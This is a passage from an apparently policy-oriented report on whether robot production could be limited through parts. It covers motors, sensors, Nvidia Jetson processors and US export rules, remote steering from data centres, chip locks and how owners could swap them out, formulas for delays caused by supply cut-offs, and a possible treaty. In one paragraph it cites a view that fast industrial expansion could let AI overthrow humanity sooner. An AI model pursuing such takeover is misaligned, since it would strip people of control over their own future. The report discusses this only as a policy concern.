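No single state could cut off the others from most of these parts. MERICS cites a Chinese ranking of competitiveness in motors, reducers, screws and sensors that gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. Losing Chinese suppliers would be expensive for other countries, but a company could still build a robot arm at the higher price. *Is China Leading the Robotics Revolution?* (Grant-Chapman, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the materials for an arm cost less than half as much in China as in the United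 States.

Robot makers might suffer first in a sudden shortage. CSET expects component makers to favour their main customers, such as aerospace companies, because robot makers order small quantities of many different parts. Higher bids and larger orders would reduce this disadvantage.

Coreless motors are the most likely exception, since three Western companies supply most of them and the winding is difficult. Denying them to China could delay good robot hands, which matter a great deal for replacing human labour. But designers can use small iron-core motors instead and program the drive to counteract the uneven torque. A complete cut-off would give humanoids clumsier hands, but would probably reduce the number of humanoids built only if buyers no longer wanted them.

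Six-axis force sensors look more promising because one company may supply nearly all of China's humanoid makers, and Beijing could easily count its output. But that count would miss robots built without force sensors, and several Chinese competitors could take over the company's orders.

High-end encoders are hard to make, but most robots don't need them. These encoders may matter more in the machines that grind reducers and roller screws. Japan and Germany could strengthen a ban on exporting such machines by also withholding the best encoders from Chinese machine-tool makers, but this would affect robot production as slowly as the ban itself.

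## Processors and control chips

A humanoid contains dozens of chips, and some are far harder to replace than others. The microcontroller in each joint costs a few dollars and can come from any of a dozen companies. The main processor, which runs the AI model, can cost thousands of dollars, and in many robots it comes from Nvidia. Data-centre chips train the model and can also run it remotely, sending the robot commands over a network.

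### Nvidia's robot computers

Nvidia sells its robot processors as Jetson modules, boards the size of a drinks coaster that hold a processor and memory. Nvidia says the companies building on the latest generation, Jetson Thor, include 1X, Agile Robots, Amazon Robotics, Boston Dynamics, Fanuc, Hitachi and Techman Robot. China Daily's *Nvidia to partner with Unitree Robotics on robotics system* (2026) reports that Nvidia is also selling researchers a Unitree H2 humanoid fitted with Thor. The Chinese humanoid maker UBTech uses the older Jetson Orin, and Tesla designs its own chips.

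Nvidia's advertised speeds are hard to compare. The company counts 4-bit operations for Thor but 8-bit operations for Orin, and it assumes that half the numbers in a model are zeros, which the chip can skip. The middle column of the table shows the speeds converted to 8-bit operations with no skipping.

| Module | Advertised peak, trillion operations a second | Comparable 8-bit rate | Memory | Power | Price each, in bulk |
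|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thor T5000 | 2,070 | 517 | 128 GB | 40–130 W | $4,999 |
| Thor T4000 | 1,200 | 300 | 64 GB | 40–70 W | $2,999 |
| Thor T3000 | 865 | about 216 | 32 GB | About half the T5000's | On sale from early 2027 |
| AGX Orin 64GB | 275 | about 138 | 64 GB | 15–60 W | $2,999 |
| AGX Orin 32GB | 200 | about 100 | 32 GB | 15–40 W | $1,799 |

The T5000 is less than four times as fast as Orin at equal precision, although Nvidia advertises it as more than 7.5 times as fast.

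The prices date from July 2026, when Nvidia raised the T5000 from $2,999 and doubled the price of the smaller Orin, according to Notebookcheck's *Nvidia quietly increases Jetson prices by up to 101%*. Observers attributed the increases to the cost of memory. In the same month, Nvidia reported that UBTech and Agile Robots had cut their software's memory use by up to 15 gigabytes and moved from the 64-gigabyte Orin to the 32-gigabyte one, which saves $1,200 a robot at the new prices. This suggests that a robot maker short of chips can partly compensate with more efficient software, though the evidence is a vendor's own success story.

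Chips make up 5 to 10 percent of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to Evidence Engineering. Nvidia's best chip, the T5000, is too expensive for the cheapest humanoids. It would cost almost a third as much as an entire $16,000 Unitree G1 and 85 percent as much as Unitree's $5,900 R1.

Thor belongs to Nvidia's Blackwell family, which TSMC makes on a 4-nanometre-class process that requires EUV lithography. Samsung made Orin on an 8-nanometre process that does not need it. A factory without EUV machines can therefore make a main processor good enough for some of today's humanoids.

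### Jetson under US export rules

Chinese robot makers can apparently still buy Jetson modules freely. The US Commerce Department's main rule on AI chips, as it stood after October 2023, gives each chip a score:

$$\text{score} = \text{trillion operations per second} \times \text{bits per operation}.$$

The operation rate used in the score does not count operations skipped because they involve zeros. A chip that scores 4,800 or more needs an export licence for China. Some slower chips also need one, but only if their makers design or market them for data centres. The T5000 scores about 4,140. If that threshold still applies, the T5000 does not need a licence, but a successor 16 percent faster would.

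This could change soon. EconoTimes' *U.S. Weighs New Export Controls on Nvidia's Jetson Robotics Chips* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 US officials were considering controls on Jetson, possibly including the Orin and the much weaker Nano, but hadn't decided which models to cover, if any. EconoTimes is a minor outlet and the article names no officials, so this is weak evidence of what the government will do.

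A control that covered Orin would be awkward to write because Orin scores only about 1,100, and a general threshold that low would also cover many gaming graphics cards. Officials could name robot modules instead, but then robot makers could buy the gaming cards. In *Nvidia Jetson price increase by up to 100%*, a discussion among robot developers, one participant compares Thor's graphics processor to a cheap gaming card's and suggests using a laptop graphics module instead. The same developer sees no real alternative to Nvidia for programs written in CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, unless someone rewrites them. Nvidia's gaming cards also run CUDA, so robot makers could switch to them without rewriting those programs.

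### What a robot model needs

Cosmos 3 Edge, a model that Nvidia released in July 2026 for robots to run on board, has 4 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A model divides its camera images and instructions into small pieces called tokens, and processing one token takes about two operations per parameter. With $P$ parameters, $n$ tokens per decision and $f$ decisions a second, the required rate is

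$$R = 2Pnf.$$

Suppose two camera images and an instruction make 1,000 tokens, and the model computes a new movement five times a second. Then $R$ is 40 trillion operations a second. Chips typically reach 40 percent of their peak rate, so the robot needs one rated at about 100 trillion operations a second.

The larger Orin, at 138 trillion, can do this, and the T5000 has five times the computing power needed. The Rockchip RK3588, a Chinese processor common in cheap robots, is rated at only 6 trillion, so it would need more than three seconds per decision.

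Memory speed can matter more than the operation rate. The chip has to read every parameter at least once per decision, and some robot models run through their parameters about ten times to refine a movement. For a model with 4 billion parameters at one byte each, ten passes per decision and five decisions a second require reading 200 gigabytes a second. Orin can read 205 gigabytes a second, and the T5000 and T3000 can each read 273. Their equal memory speed probably explains why Nvidia expects the T3000 to run models about as well as the T5000 with less than half the operation rate. Operation rate alone would therefore be a poor basis for an export rule on these chips.

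These figures are for a small model. A model with 40 billion parameters would need a chip rated at 1,000 trillion operations a second, which the T5000 reaches only with 4-bit numbers. Robots could still use older chips in parallel. Four large Orins roughly match a T5000, but they cost about $12,000 and draw up to 240 watts, compared with $5,000 and 130 watts for the T5000. At 240 watts, the chips alone would empty a 2-kilowatt-hour battery in about eight hours. A state denied better chips would surely accept this handicap.

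### Chinese processors

Chinese robots already use very different computers. Unitree sells the basic G1 without an Nvidia module, and the robot reportedly uses a Rockchip processor to control movement. The version for researchers is offered with an Nvidia Orin module. XPeng, a Chinese carmaker, says its Iron humanoid has three of its own Turing chips, which together can perform 2,250 trillion operations a second. D-Robotics, which grew out of the car-chip designer Horizon Robotics, advertises a robot computer rated at 560 trillion.

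On paper, the D-Robotics computer matches a T5000, but companies count operations differently, and independent tests are scarce. According to EconoTimes, Chinese alternatives may be slower, and switching from Jetson would require companies to revise software, adapt models and repeat tests. This work might take 6 to 18 months for a robot maker with an Orin-class computer.

Chips designed in China may also depend on foreign factories, since Chinese designers have often used TSMC. If they lost access, SMIC could make Orin-class processors, because it already produces 7-nanometre-class chips for Huawei without EUV. The quantities needed are small. If each processor took up 400 square millimetres and half of them worked, a wafer would yield about 70 usable processors. With one processor each, the 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would need around 700 wafers, and a million humanoids would need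 about 14,000. SMIC would have to divert these wafers from phone and data-centre chips, but the government could order it to do so if it gave robots high enough priority.

### A limit on capable robots

Industrial arms don't need powerful processors, and neither do humanoids that dance on stage. Epoch AI finds that robots that handle objects commercially mostly work in controlled places such as warehouses, where the tasks are simple. Restricting these chips would instead affect robots that have to deal with unfamiliar objects and rooms.

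Limiting robots' main processors would do little to reduce the number of robot bodies that exist when the software improves, although processors look like the right target to people who worry about AI systems replacing human labour. A robot with a weak processor can still have a capable body. A factory could build a million humanoids with cheap computers, sell them for simple work and upgrade them later by plugging in a better module. The limit would work only while governments also kept millions of spare modules from accumulating.

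### Microcontrollers

Almost every robot contains microcontrollers, including robots that need no AI processor. Microcontrollers are also among the easiest chips to make. A joint controller might correct the motor current 20,000 times a second and use 1,000 instructions each time, or 20 million instructions a second. An ordinary microcontroller running at 170 megahertz can execute well over 100 million instructions a second.

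TrendForce's *Humanoid Robots to Become the Next US-China Battleground* (2025) says that high-performance microcontrollers from the American companies Texas Instruments and Analog Devices strengthen the US position. STMicroelectronics, Infineon and NXP in Europe, Renesas in Japan, Microchip in the United States, and GigaDevice and HPMicro in China also sell microcontrollers that can run a motor. Manufacturers typically make these chips with 40-nanometre or older processes, which many factories around the world can handle.

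Robots use so few microcontrollers that a cap on robot production would also be hard to enforce through the supply of these chips. At 30 joint microcontrollers per robot, the 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would need about 1.5 million, or 0.005 percent of a world output of roughly 30 billion. At 10 square millimetres per chip, the 1.5 million would fit on little more than 200 wafers.

A sudden chip shortage could still disrupt robot production. In 2021, car factories around the world stopped because they couldn't get cheap microcontrollers, and redesigning a circuit board for another brand takes months. But carmakers needed billions of chips, while a humanoid maker needs so few that it could buy several years' supply from distributors.

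### Running the model in a data centre

A robot maker that can't get good onboard processors can run the AI model in a data centre. The robot sends camera images over a network and receives movement commands back. A model that makes five decisions a second has 200 milliseconds for each, so a 50-millisecond network delay is tolerable. Balance needs much faster corrections, but a cheap onboard chip can handle those.

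Controlling robots remotely takes few chips. Nvidia's H100 can perform nearly 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 40 percent of that rate, one H100 could run the model in the earlier example for about 20 robots. The 50,000 humanoids projected for 2026 would need 2,500 H100s if they all worked at once. Ten million robots would need 500,000, or about 3 percent of the world's AI computing power in January 2026.

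Smuggled chips alone would be enough to control millions of humanoid robots. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China through 2025, about a third of the country's total, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If each H100 equivalent can control 20 robots, 660,000 of them could control about 13 million humanoids. An international limit on data-centre chips would therefore have to be extremely tight before it limited the number of robots.

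The operator of a data centre that steers robots remotely can stop them by disconnecting the customer. These robots also stop doing useful work when the connection fails, so they are poorly suited to a mine, a rural road or a battlefield where an enemy jams radio signals.

American rules increasingly cover such remote use. CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a temporary rule to limit foreign access to advanced chips through data centres in other countries. The rule restricts exports to data centres that provide "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under US arms embargoes, including China, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China*. Nvidia has warned customers that they could face lawsuits for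 serving Chinese clients, according to Morales' *Nvidia warns customers of new US rule* (2026). A few thousand chips steering robots may not count as a significant volume, and these restrictions do not stop a Chinese robot from using a data centre in China.

Remote steering also changes the danger of hijacking. Vermeer and colleagues list onboard computing, mobility and dexterity among the features that together could create a systemic vulnerability. A robot with little onboard computing can do less harm once someone cuts its connection. But if one data centre commands a million robots, an attacker who breaks into it gains control of all of them.

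### Training compute isn't the bottleneck

Limiting the chips that train robot models would not slow their development much at present. Epoch AI estimated the training compute of 26 models tested on real robots that handle objects, and compared the largest with frontier AI models. In August 2025 the robot models typically used about 1 percent as much compute. The gap can't come from a lack of chips, because many of the strongest robot models come from laboratories that also train much larger models. Epoch AI considers a shortage of robot data a key constraint and thinks hardware may also play a role.

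The comparison if anything overstates what robot training needs, because Epoch AI's estimates include the computing used to train any language or image model inside the robot model. The largest robot-specific training effort that Epoch AI found took about $10^{23}$ operations, which 100 H100s could do in a month. But the estimates leave out the computing used to run simulations and generate artificial training data, and both uses may be growing. The estimates are also more than a year old.

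Sartor and Thompson (2024) seem to contradict this finding. In a meta-analysis of 327 papers, they found that robot models improve with more data, larger size and more computing. Both findings can be true, since extra computing helps less when training data is too scarce. Amelia Michael, Alden's colleague, adds that the small vision-language models used in robot models already recognise objects and understand commands well enough, so a new frontier model rarely produces a better robot.

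If data became plentiful, developers could scale up by a factor of 100 before reaching the size of frontier models, and Epoch AI warns that robots might then improve quickly. A limit on training chips would start to matter at that point. Limiting the number of robots could matter earlier, because much of the scarce data comes from people operating robots by hand. Developers can also use videos and simulators, so limiting robots would slow them but not stop them.

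### Locks built into the chip

Governments could also require chips that refuse to work without permission. Three kinds of lock are plausible for a robot:

- **Signed firmware.** The maker burns a cryptographic key into the chip, and at start-up the chip runs only software that carries a matching signature. This could enforce a speed limit or prevent a robot from running an unapproved model.
- **Activation licences.** Each chip needs a signed permit tied to its own identity, and stops working when the permit expires. An authority that issued 100,000 permits would limit the number of working robots with that chip to 100,000.
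- **Location checks.** A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a reply after 10 milliseconds proves that the chip is within 1,000 kilometres.

Location checks suit data centres better than robots. A 30-millisecond delay from a mobile connection adds 3,000 kilometres to the radius within which the robot could be, so the check may not show which country it is in. Chipmakers are developing the method for data centres. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* reports that Nvidia will require some foreign cloud companies to use its tracking technology, and that a bill in Congress would require chipmakers to track advanced AI processors. If Jetson modules fell under such a law, a permit that expired after three months offline would be more useful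 than a precise location.

A hostile owner can replace a locked Jetson module instead of breaking its cryptography. The module plugs into the robot through a connector, and the joints take commands from whatever computer is plugged in there. The owner can fit a Chinese processor or a gaming graphics card and load different software. Writing new drivers and retuning the robot's movements could take a skilled team months the first time, but the same method would then work on every robot of that model. The owner could even leave the original module switched on in a permitted country, where it would keep passing its location checks.

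Manufacturers could make this harder by putting locks in the joints too, so that each microcontroller accepts commands only from the computer it shipped with. The owner would then have to replace 20 to 30 drive boards as well. Drives are easy to design, so a state or a large company could replace them, but most businesses wouldn't risk their warranty and service contract. Built-in locks would therefore be fairly good at keeping ordinary buyers within a limit, but nearly useless against a government that had abandoned the limit.

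Locks also give great power to whoever holds the keys. Neither China nor the United States would accept robots that the other could switch off. An attacker who stole the signing key could put a valid signature on the malicious update that Vermeer and colleagues fear, then send it to every robot at once.

### Chips on the scorecard

Of the three, the main processor is the best candidate for supply limits, but restricting it would reduce what robots can do much more than how many there are. The replacement times are rough guesses.

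| Question | Main processors | Microcontrollers | Data-centre chips that steer robots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can inspectors find it? | Few plants for Thor-class chips, more for Orin-class | Too many old plants to watch | Few leading-edge plants; large data centres are visible |
| Can a holder keep it from others? | Poorly; modules are small and gaming cards can replace them | Very poorly | Partly; about 660,000 H100 equivalents smuggled to China through 2025 |
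| Does counting it limit the product? | Only robots that run large models on board | Hardly; robots use 0.005% of output | Badly; one H100 might steer 20 robots |
| How concentrated is supply? | Nvidia leads, but no reliable shares | Low; at least nine suitable suppliers | Designers 0.48 by company, 0.94 by country |
| Is it necessary? | Not for simple robots; matching a T5000 with Orins adds about $7,000 and 110 W | Yes, but brands are interchangeable after redesign | No, if the robot has a good onboard processor |
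| Who else needs it? | Cars, drones, smart cameras | Nearly every electrical product | AI companies, which use almost all of them |
| How soon can buyers replace it? | China: 6–18 months for Orin-class, perhaps over 36 for Thor-class | Under 6 months | Probably over 36 months for China |
| Who holds it, and do they want restraint? | United States, Taiwan, South Korea; China for weaker chips | United States, Europe, Japan, China | United States, Taiwan, Netherlands; US is also the largest user |

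## Estimating how long a cut-off would slow robot production

Estimating the delay from a cut-off requires four numbers: how much of the part robot makers have in stock, how much supply would remain, how long they would take to replace the lost supply, and how fast robot production was growing before the cut-off. Few of these numbers are public, so the results below are ranges, some of them wide.

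### A temporary cut-off

Suppose robot makers have enough of a part for $C$ months when supply stops, and need $T$ months to replace their supplier. Production then stops for $T - C$ months. If they have three months of stock and need a year to replace the supplier, production stops for nine months.

Few cut-offs are complete. British companies' biggest problem with rare earths in 2025 was late deliveries, as Sanderson (2026), in *China and Rare Earth Supply Chains*, found for the Royal United Services Institute. If a fraction $s$ of the former supply still arrives, the stock lasts $C/(1-s)$ months, and production then falls to $s$ of its old level instead of to zero. The output lost, in months of normal production, is

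$$L = (1-s)\left(T - \frac{C}{1-s}\right) = (1-s)\,T - C.$$

In the same example, with 40 percent of supply still arriving, robot makers lose 4.2 months of output instead of nine.

This formula treats demand as constant. If output doubles every year, a stock that would last 12 months at today's rate lasts only about nine. Replacing the lost supply also becomes harder, because robot makers who have regained 90 percent of their former supply after a year have only 45 percent of what they would be using by then without the cut-off.

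The formula also assumes that all replacement supply arrives at the end of the wait. If supply instead rises steadily from the first month, the total shortfall halves and $L$ becomes $(1-s)T/2 - C$. Lost output differs from delay, too. Robot makers who keep building factories during the gap could return straight to their old growth path, and would be short only of the robots they didn't build. If they lay off workers and cancel orders for other parts, production could stay behind for longer than the gap.

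### A lasting limit

Now suppose that a control permanently leaves robot makers with a fraction $s$ of the parts they would have bought, and that this smaller supply grows at the old rate. If output doubles every $D$ months, it falls behind by

$$\Delta = D\,\log_2\frac{1}{s}.$$

A limit that leaves 40 percent of supply delays production by 1.3 doublings, and one that leaves 10 percent delays it by 3.3. If production doubles every 12 months, these delays are 16 and 40 months. The limit sets production back once and doesn't slow its growth afterwards. A fixed ceiling on the number of robots is much stricter, because once production reaches it, the delay grows by a month every month.

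The remaining suppliers may well grow faster than the old rate, since they have gained customers. If they double output every 9 months in a market that would have doubled every 12, a supply that starts at 40 percent of its former level takes about four years to reach the level it would have had without the cut-off. Robot makers can also use less of the part. Halving the amount in each robot makes 40 percent of the parts enough for 80 percent of the robots, which shortens the delay from 1.3 doublings to 0.3.

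The total number of robots responds more slowly than annual output because the robots already built keep working. If the robot population had also been doubling every year, limiting output to 40 percent of its expected level would put the population six months behind after one year and 13 months behind after three.

The limit would slow production far more if robots were building most of the new robots, because growth would then depend on the number of robots already made. A limit that always held output to 40 percent of what those robots could produce would lengthen a 12-month doubling time to 30 months. But inspectors would have to hold every new generation of factories to the same limit, including factories that made the controlled part themselves.

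### How fast robot production doubles

The number of industrial robots in use grew by 9 percent in 2025, and IFR expects annual installations to grow more slowly over the next three years than they did in 2025. Humanoid production is growing much faster, but from a tiny base.

Analysts disagree about the size of that base. IDC counted about 18,000 humanoids for 2025, according to CGTN (2026), while Omdia counted 13,000 and Counterpoint 16,000. Таралеж's *Пет милиона робота вече работят във фабрики по целия свят* (2026), a Bulgarian news report, says the IFR counted only about 7,000 sold for industrial and professional use. Estimates of growth are much closer. Counterpoint Research found that shipments in the first half of 2026 were nearly four times those of a year earlier. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) gives Smart Analytics Global's figure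 as 3.7 times.

Growth may be slowing a little. Companies shipped over 16,000 humanoids in the third quarter of 2026, according to ITHome's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026), up from about 11,000 a quarter in the first half. Factory and warehouse projects were still trials, and most of the increase came from robots that serve visitors in parks, shops and other public places. A cut-off in 2026 would therefore mainly have delayed these visitor-service robots.

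For the rest of the decade, Smart Analytics Global expects shipments to rise from 60,000 in 2026 to half a million in 2030. IDC's *From Task Execution to Value Creation* (2026) forecasts growth of nearly 95 percent a year, and Bank of America, as cited by Таралеж, forecasts a rise from 90,000 in 2026 to 1.2 million in 2030.

| What is growing | Evidence | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | Up 9% in 2025 | 8 years |
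| Industrial robots installed per year | Up 11% in 2025 | 6.6 years |
| The same, forecast | 655,000 in 2026, 806,000 in 2029 | 10 years |
| Humanoids shipped | Up nearly fourfold in a year | 6 months |
| The same, latest quarter | 16,000, from about 11,000 a quarter | 8 months |
| The same, forecasts to 2030 | Three research firms and banks | 12–16 months |
| Robots that build robots | Davidson and Hadshar's estimate | About 1 year, perhaps a few |

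The length of the delay depends as much on the doubling time as on the severity of the limit. A limit that left 40 percent of supply would set humanoid production back by 16 months at a 12-month doubling time, but industrial robot installations by almost nine years at their 2025 growth rate.

Davidson and Hadshar reach the last figure in the table in two ways. In their Forethought appendix, they first compare the value of what American factories produced in 2022 with the value of the factories' buildings and machines. The factories produced $2.6 for every $5.4 of capital, so if all their output had gone into more factories, the capital would have doubled in about two years. Better direction by AI could make this two to four times faster, although complex factories often take more than a year to build.

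The other estimate starts from a $100,000 humanoid that works day and night at twice the average worker's pace. It would do $240,000 worth of American manual labour a year and so pay for itself in five months. But doubling the robot population that fast would require building new factories within weeks, which now takes one to two years. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimated doubling time to one or two years, then halve it because AI would replace the engineers and managers whose pay is part of a robot's cost.

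The main text gives the result as about a year and the end of the appendix gives it as "a few years", so a range of one to three years seems fair. The paper also predicts that the growth rate will double after the robot population has doubled one to five times, because production would become cheaper with experience. A limit that set growth back by 1.3 doublings would then delay it by eight months instead of 16.

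### Two cases

In the table, (a) marks an assumed input. The replacement times for reducers and screws are the rough guesses from their scorecard. "Output lost" is measured in months of normal production by the makers who are cut off.

| Part withheld | Stock, months | Supply left | Replacement, months | Output lost, months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From makers outside China** | | | | |
| Heavy rare earths, if robot makers outbid others | 2–4 (a) | None at first (a) | 6–12 (a) | 2–10 |
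| Heavy rare earths, if all buyers share the shortage | 2–4 (a) | 10–30% (a) | 36–60 (a) | 21–52 |
| **From makers inside China** | | | | |
| Strain-wave reducers | 2–6 (a) | 35% | 12–24 (a) | 2–14 |
| RV reducers | 2–6 (a) | 30–60% (a) | 24–36 (a) | 4–23 |
| Planetary roller screws | 2–6 (a) | 20–40% (a) | 24–48 (a) | 8–36 |
| Reducers and screws, if humanoid makers redesign | 2–6 (a) | 50% (a) | 6–12 (a) | 0–4 |

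No robot maker publishes its stock of magnets, so the first two rows use a figure for carmakers. SMM reports that most carmakers keep two to four months' supply of rare-earth materials.

The nearest evidence for the remaining supply is the IEA's forecast for 2035. Even after planned expansions, existing plants outside China would meet about 25 percent of demand outside China for refined magnet rare earths and well below 20 percent for magnets. Heavy rare earths are probably scarcer than magnet rare earths as a whole, but demand is lower today than it will be in 2035, so a remaining supply of 10 to 30 percent is a reasonable assumption.

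Buyers in general would wait years for alternative supplies. The shortest estimate is an optimistic one: in *Rare Earths 101 Part 2*, van Dyke (2026) puts the United States and Japan three to five years from meaningful independence. She argues that they already know the chemistry and can expand existing plants. Redesigning motors has been no quicker for carmakers. In mid-2025, S&P Global (2025) found that few if any carmakers outside China had eliminated dysprosium and terbium from their motors.

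The first row is more realistic for robot makers because they need so little metal. Makers outside China shipped under 3 percent of the world's humanoids in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count. Three percent of the 50,000 projected for the year is 1,500 robots, which need about 86 kilograms of heavy rare earths. Lynas packs its output in 55-pound (25-kilogram) cans, according to Mint's *The Pentagon needed rare earths—and found a supplier in Malaysia* (2026), so four cans would be enough. The six to 12 months in the table are the time needed to get someone to turn the metal into suitable magnets and to test them in the joints. A company that already had a year's worth of finished magnets, about five tonnes for all 1,500 robots, would lose no production.

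If every humanoid maker outside China stopped production, world humanoid shipments would fall by only 3 percent. That is a delay of about two weeks if shipments double every 12 months. Withholding heavy rare earths could therefore ruin an American humanoid company without noticeably slowing world robot production.

Japan and Europe could affect far more humanoids by withholding gears and screws from China, which makes nearly all humanoids. The number depends on whether Chinese makers redesign their robots. The 35 percent in the table is EVSINT's figure for Chinese brands of strain-wave reducer, and it may already be too low. Many Chinese humanoids already use quasi-direct drives, so the last row assumes that half of production could continue unchanged and that the rest would switch to these drives within a year. On those assumptions, the loss is at most four months of output.

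A ban would slow production of industrial arms more, because they can't easily do without RV reducers. Foreign-owned factories in China would complicate a ban. By IFR's figures, foreign brands supplied 159,000 of the industrial robots installed in China in 2025, and they make some of these locally. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* describes a factory in Guangdong owned by KUKA, originally a German company, where robots help build a new robot every half hour. Japan would have to either cut off its own companies' Chinese plants too, or exempt them and check that their gears weren't diverted elsewhere.

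### Testing the method on yttrium

A good test would be a cut-off of another product whose users had no large alternative supplier. The Western machine-tool embargo on Russia is a poor test because China quickly replaced the European suppliers. Yttrium, a rare earth that protects turbine blades in power plants and jet engines, is closer to the two cases. Since China began licensing yttrium exports in April 2025, its exports of yttrium oxide have averaged about two-fifths of their 2023–2024 level, according to UA.News' *China extends pause on rare-earth export restrictions*.

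If yttrium users had held two to four months of stock, as carmakers did, and had kept receiving 40 percent of their usual supply, they should have run out after 3.3 to 6.7 months, between July and October 2025. But in October 2026 the Financial Times still expected Japan's stocks to last several more months.

Part of the error comes from averaging across countries. Japan received 51,000 kilograms in September 2025, so its cut-off probably began only with the dispute of January 2026. By September 2026 it was receiving 4,000 kilograms a month, 8 percent of the earlier amount. A stock of two to four months should then have run out between March and May. Japanese companies evidently had closer to a year's supply, used less, or bought some elsewhere. If companies hold a year of stock, most of the losses in the table shrink to a few months or disappear.

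The assumed replacement time looks more accurate. Lynas plans to produce yttrium in Malaysia from 2028, about three years after the licences began. That is at the short end of the 36 to 60 months assumed for heavy rare earths, though the plan could slip. In November 2026 yttrium cost about 125 times as much in Europe as in China, yet USA Rare Earth had shipped only samples from a demonstration plant, so high prices apparently can't do much to get a separation plant running sooner.

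For car magnets in 2025, the method makes the opposite error and overestimates how long stocks would last. Exports in April and May averaged roughly 40 percent of normal, so stocks should have lasted at least until July. TrendForce's *China's Rare Earth Curbs Puts EV Industry on Alert* (2025) relayed a warning in April that they could run out within months. Yet Fortune (2025) reports that several European plants and production lines had already shut by early June. Some companies have much less stock than the average, and a carmaker missing one kind of magnet can't use another. A cut-off can therefore close the first factory within weeks, even if it takes more than a year to use up the whole industry's stocks.

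### Whether the delay lasts

For people who fear AI takeover, a delay of a few months could be worth having even if production later catches up. Davidson and Hadshar note in their Forethought paper that a faster industrial expansion, other things equal, would let AI overthrow humanity sooner. A faster expansion could also give the leading country a decisive military advantage before others had time to respond. During a delay, researchers could test safety methods and governments could negotiate.

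However, scarcity raises prices, which funds new suppliers. Davidson and Hadshar themselves doubt that resources will hold back robot growth for long. They point out that shortages have never capped economic growth, because people found substitutes, used materials more efficiently and improved their mines. The human body also shows that a capable machine can consist mostly of carbon, oxygen and nitrogen. This is a good argument about the long run, but an economy can still lose several years to a shortage before overcoming it, which is more than most advocates of a delay are asking for.

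More government funding followed the 2025 controls. Governments in advanced economies committed about $65 billion to critical minerals that year, more than four times as much as in 2023, according to the IEA. In 2026 the Pentagon agreed in outline to buy $96 million of rare earths from Lynas, and an American government lender lent $565 million to the Brazilian mine Serra Verde, according to Mint.

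Much of the money has not yet reached builders. Investment in critical minerals fell by 9 percent in 2025. New refineries outside the leading country cost 20 to 150 percent more to build and about 50 percent more to run. Lynas has warned of "significant uncertainty" over a Texas plant for which the Pentagon had set aside $258 million. Dysprosium and terbium still cost about five times as much in Europe as in China, which suggests that buyers remain dependent on China.

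The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how much later delay a state gives up by cutting off supply early. Suppose suppliers beyond the state's reach can meet 10 percent of demand today, and a cut-off leads to investment that raises this to 40 percent. A later limit would then set robot makers back 1.3 doublings instead of 3.3. At a 12-month doubling time, the state has given up two years of possible delay in exchange for the months it gained from the early cut-off. Companies would also keep larger stocks after the first cut-off. The IEA puts the net cost of a one-year rare-earth stockpile for all countries outside China at only about $200 million.

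Part of that loss would happen anyway as the robot market grew. Still, a brief cut-off in 2026 or 2027 doesn't seem worthwhile, because it would mostly delay robots that greet visitors and would strengthen the supply chain before robots could do much factory work. A cut-off would be more worthwhile just before robots can build most of the next generation of robots, but nobody knows how to recognise that moment in advance.

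### Would advanced AI shorten the wait?

Replacing a part involves work that AI could do much faster, such as designing a gear or planning a production line, and physical work, such as building and testing it. If the thinking takes $T_d$ months, the physical work takes $T_p$, and AI speeds up the thinking by a factor $a$, the replacement time becomes

$$T_{\text{AI}} = \frac{T_d}{a} + T_p.$$

A reducer might, for example, take 24 months to replace, with 8 spent on design and planning and 16 on waiting for grinding machines, making prototypes and running fatigue tests. Doing the design and planning ten times faster would cut the total to about 17 months, a reduction of only 30 percent. In a complete cut-off, the time without reducers would fall by a larger percentage, because stock covers the same number of months either way. With six months of stock, it would fall from 18 months to 11.

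Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* defends the view behind this arithmetic, arguing that AI would reduce the number of design cycles but engineers would still have to build each prototype and test it through a month of hard use. The rare-earth industry has a similar problem. The IEA lists gaps in the data needed to separate rare earths and in the practical knowledge needed to make magnets to specification, and people acquire both mainly through experiments. Sanderson adds that companies outside China have lost expertise in alloy-making and the stages that follow it.

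AI might also speed up the physical work. Davidson and Hadshar guess that AI could make existing equipment two to four times as productive, which would apply to gear factories too. They also note that builders have finished very ambitious factories in under a year when they tried hard. If the physical work took eight months instead of 16, the reducer's replacement time would be about nine months and the gap would be less than three months. AI can't shorten 10,000 hours of testing, but a government in a hurry could install untested reducers and replace the ones that broke.

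Better designs could remove the need for the part. The British research agency ARIA is funding projects to replace gearboxes with arrangements of magnets and to develop clutches that would let several joints share one gearbox. Magnetic gears would weaken a control on reducers but make robot makers more dependent on magnets. A reader of the *Inference Magazine* essay suggested that a very capable AI could probably do useful work with crude hardware that companies can already mass-produce, because people learn to operate an unfamiliar remote-controlled robot within hours. Crude hardware would have more play in its joints and weaker hands, but it could contain fewer of the parts that any state can withhold.

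## What an agreement built on parts would have to contain

No government has proposed an international limit on robot production, and there seems to be no published draft of one. The nearest model is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett works. It would ban the development of superintelligence, meaning AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity, and create an international agency to track AI chips. MIRI calls the draft's numbers guesses and says it has little expertise in international law. A robot agreement would face many of the same choices, starting with what to control.

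### Which robots count

The United States already has a legal definition of an advanced robot. In July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC, 2026) stopped approving new models of foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices", which can't go on sale without its approval. According to Mondaq's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices To The Covered List*, the definition covers machines that move over the ground, work at a distance from a human operator and weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kilograms), including any docking station. They must also have a sensor, control software and a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second.

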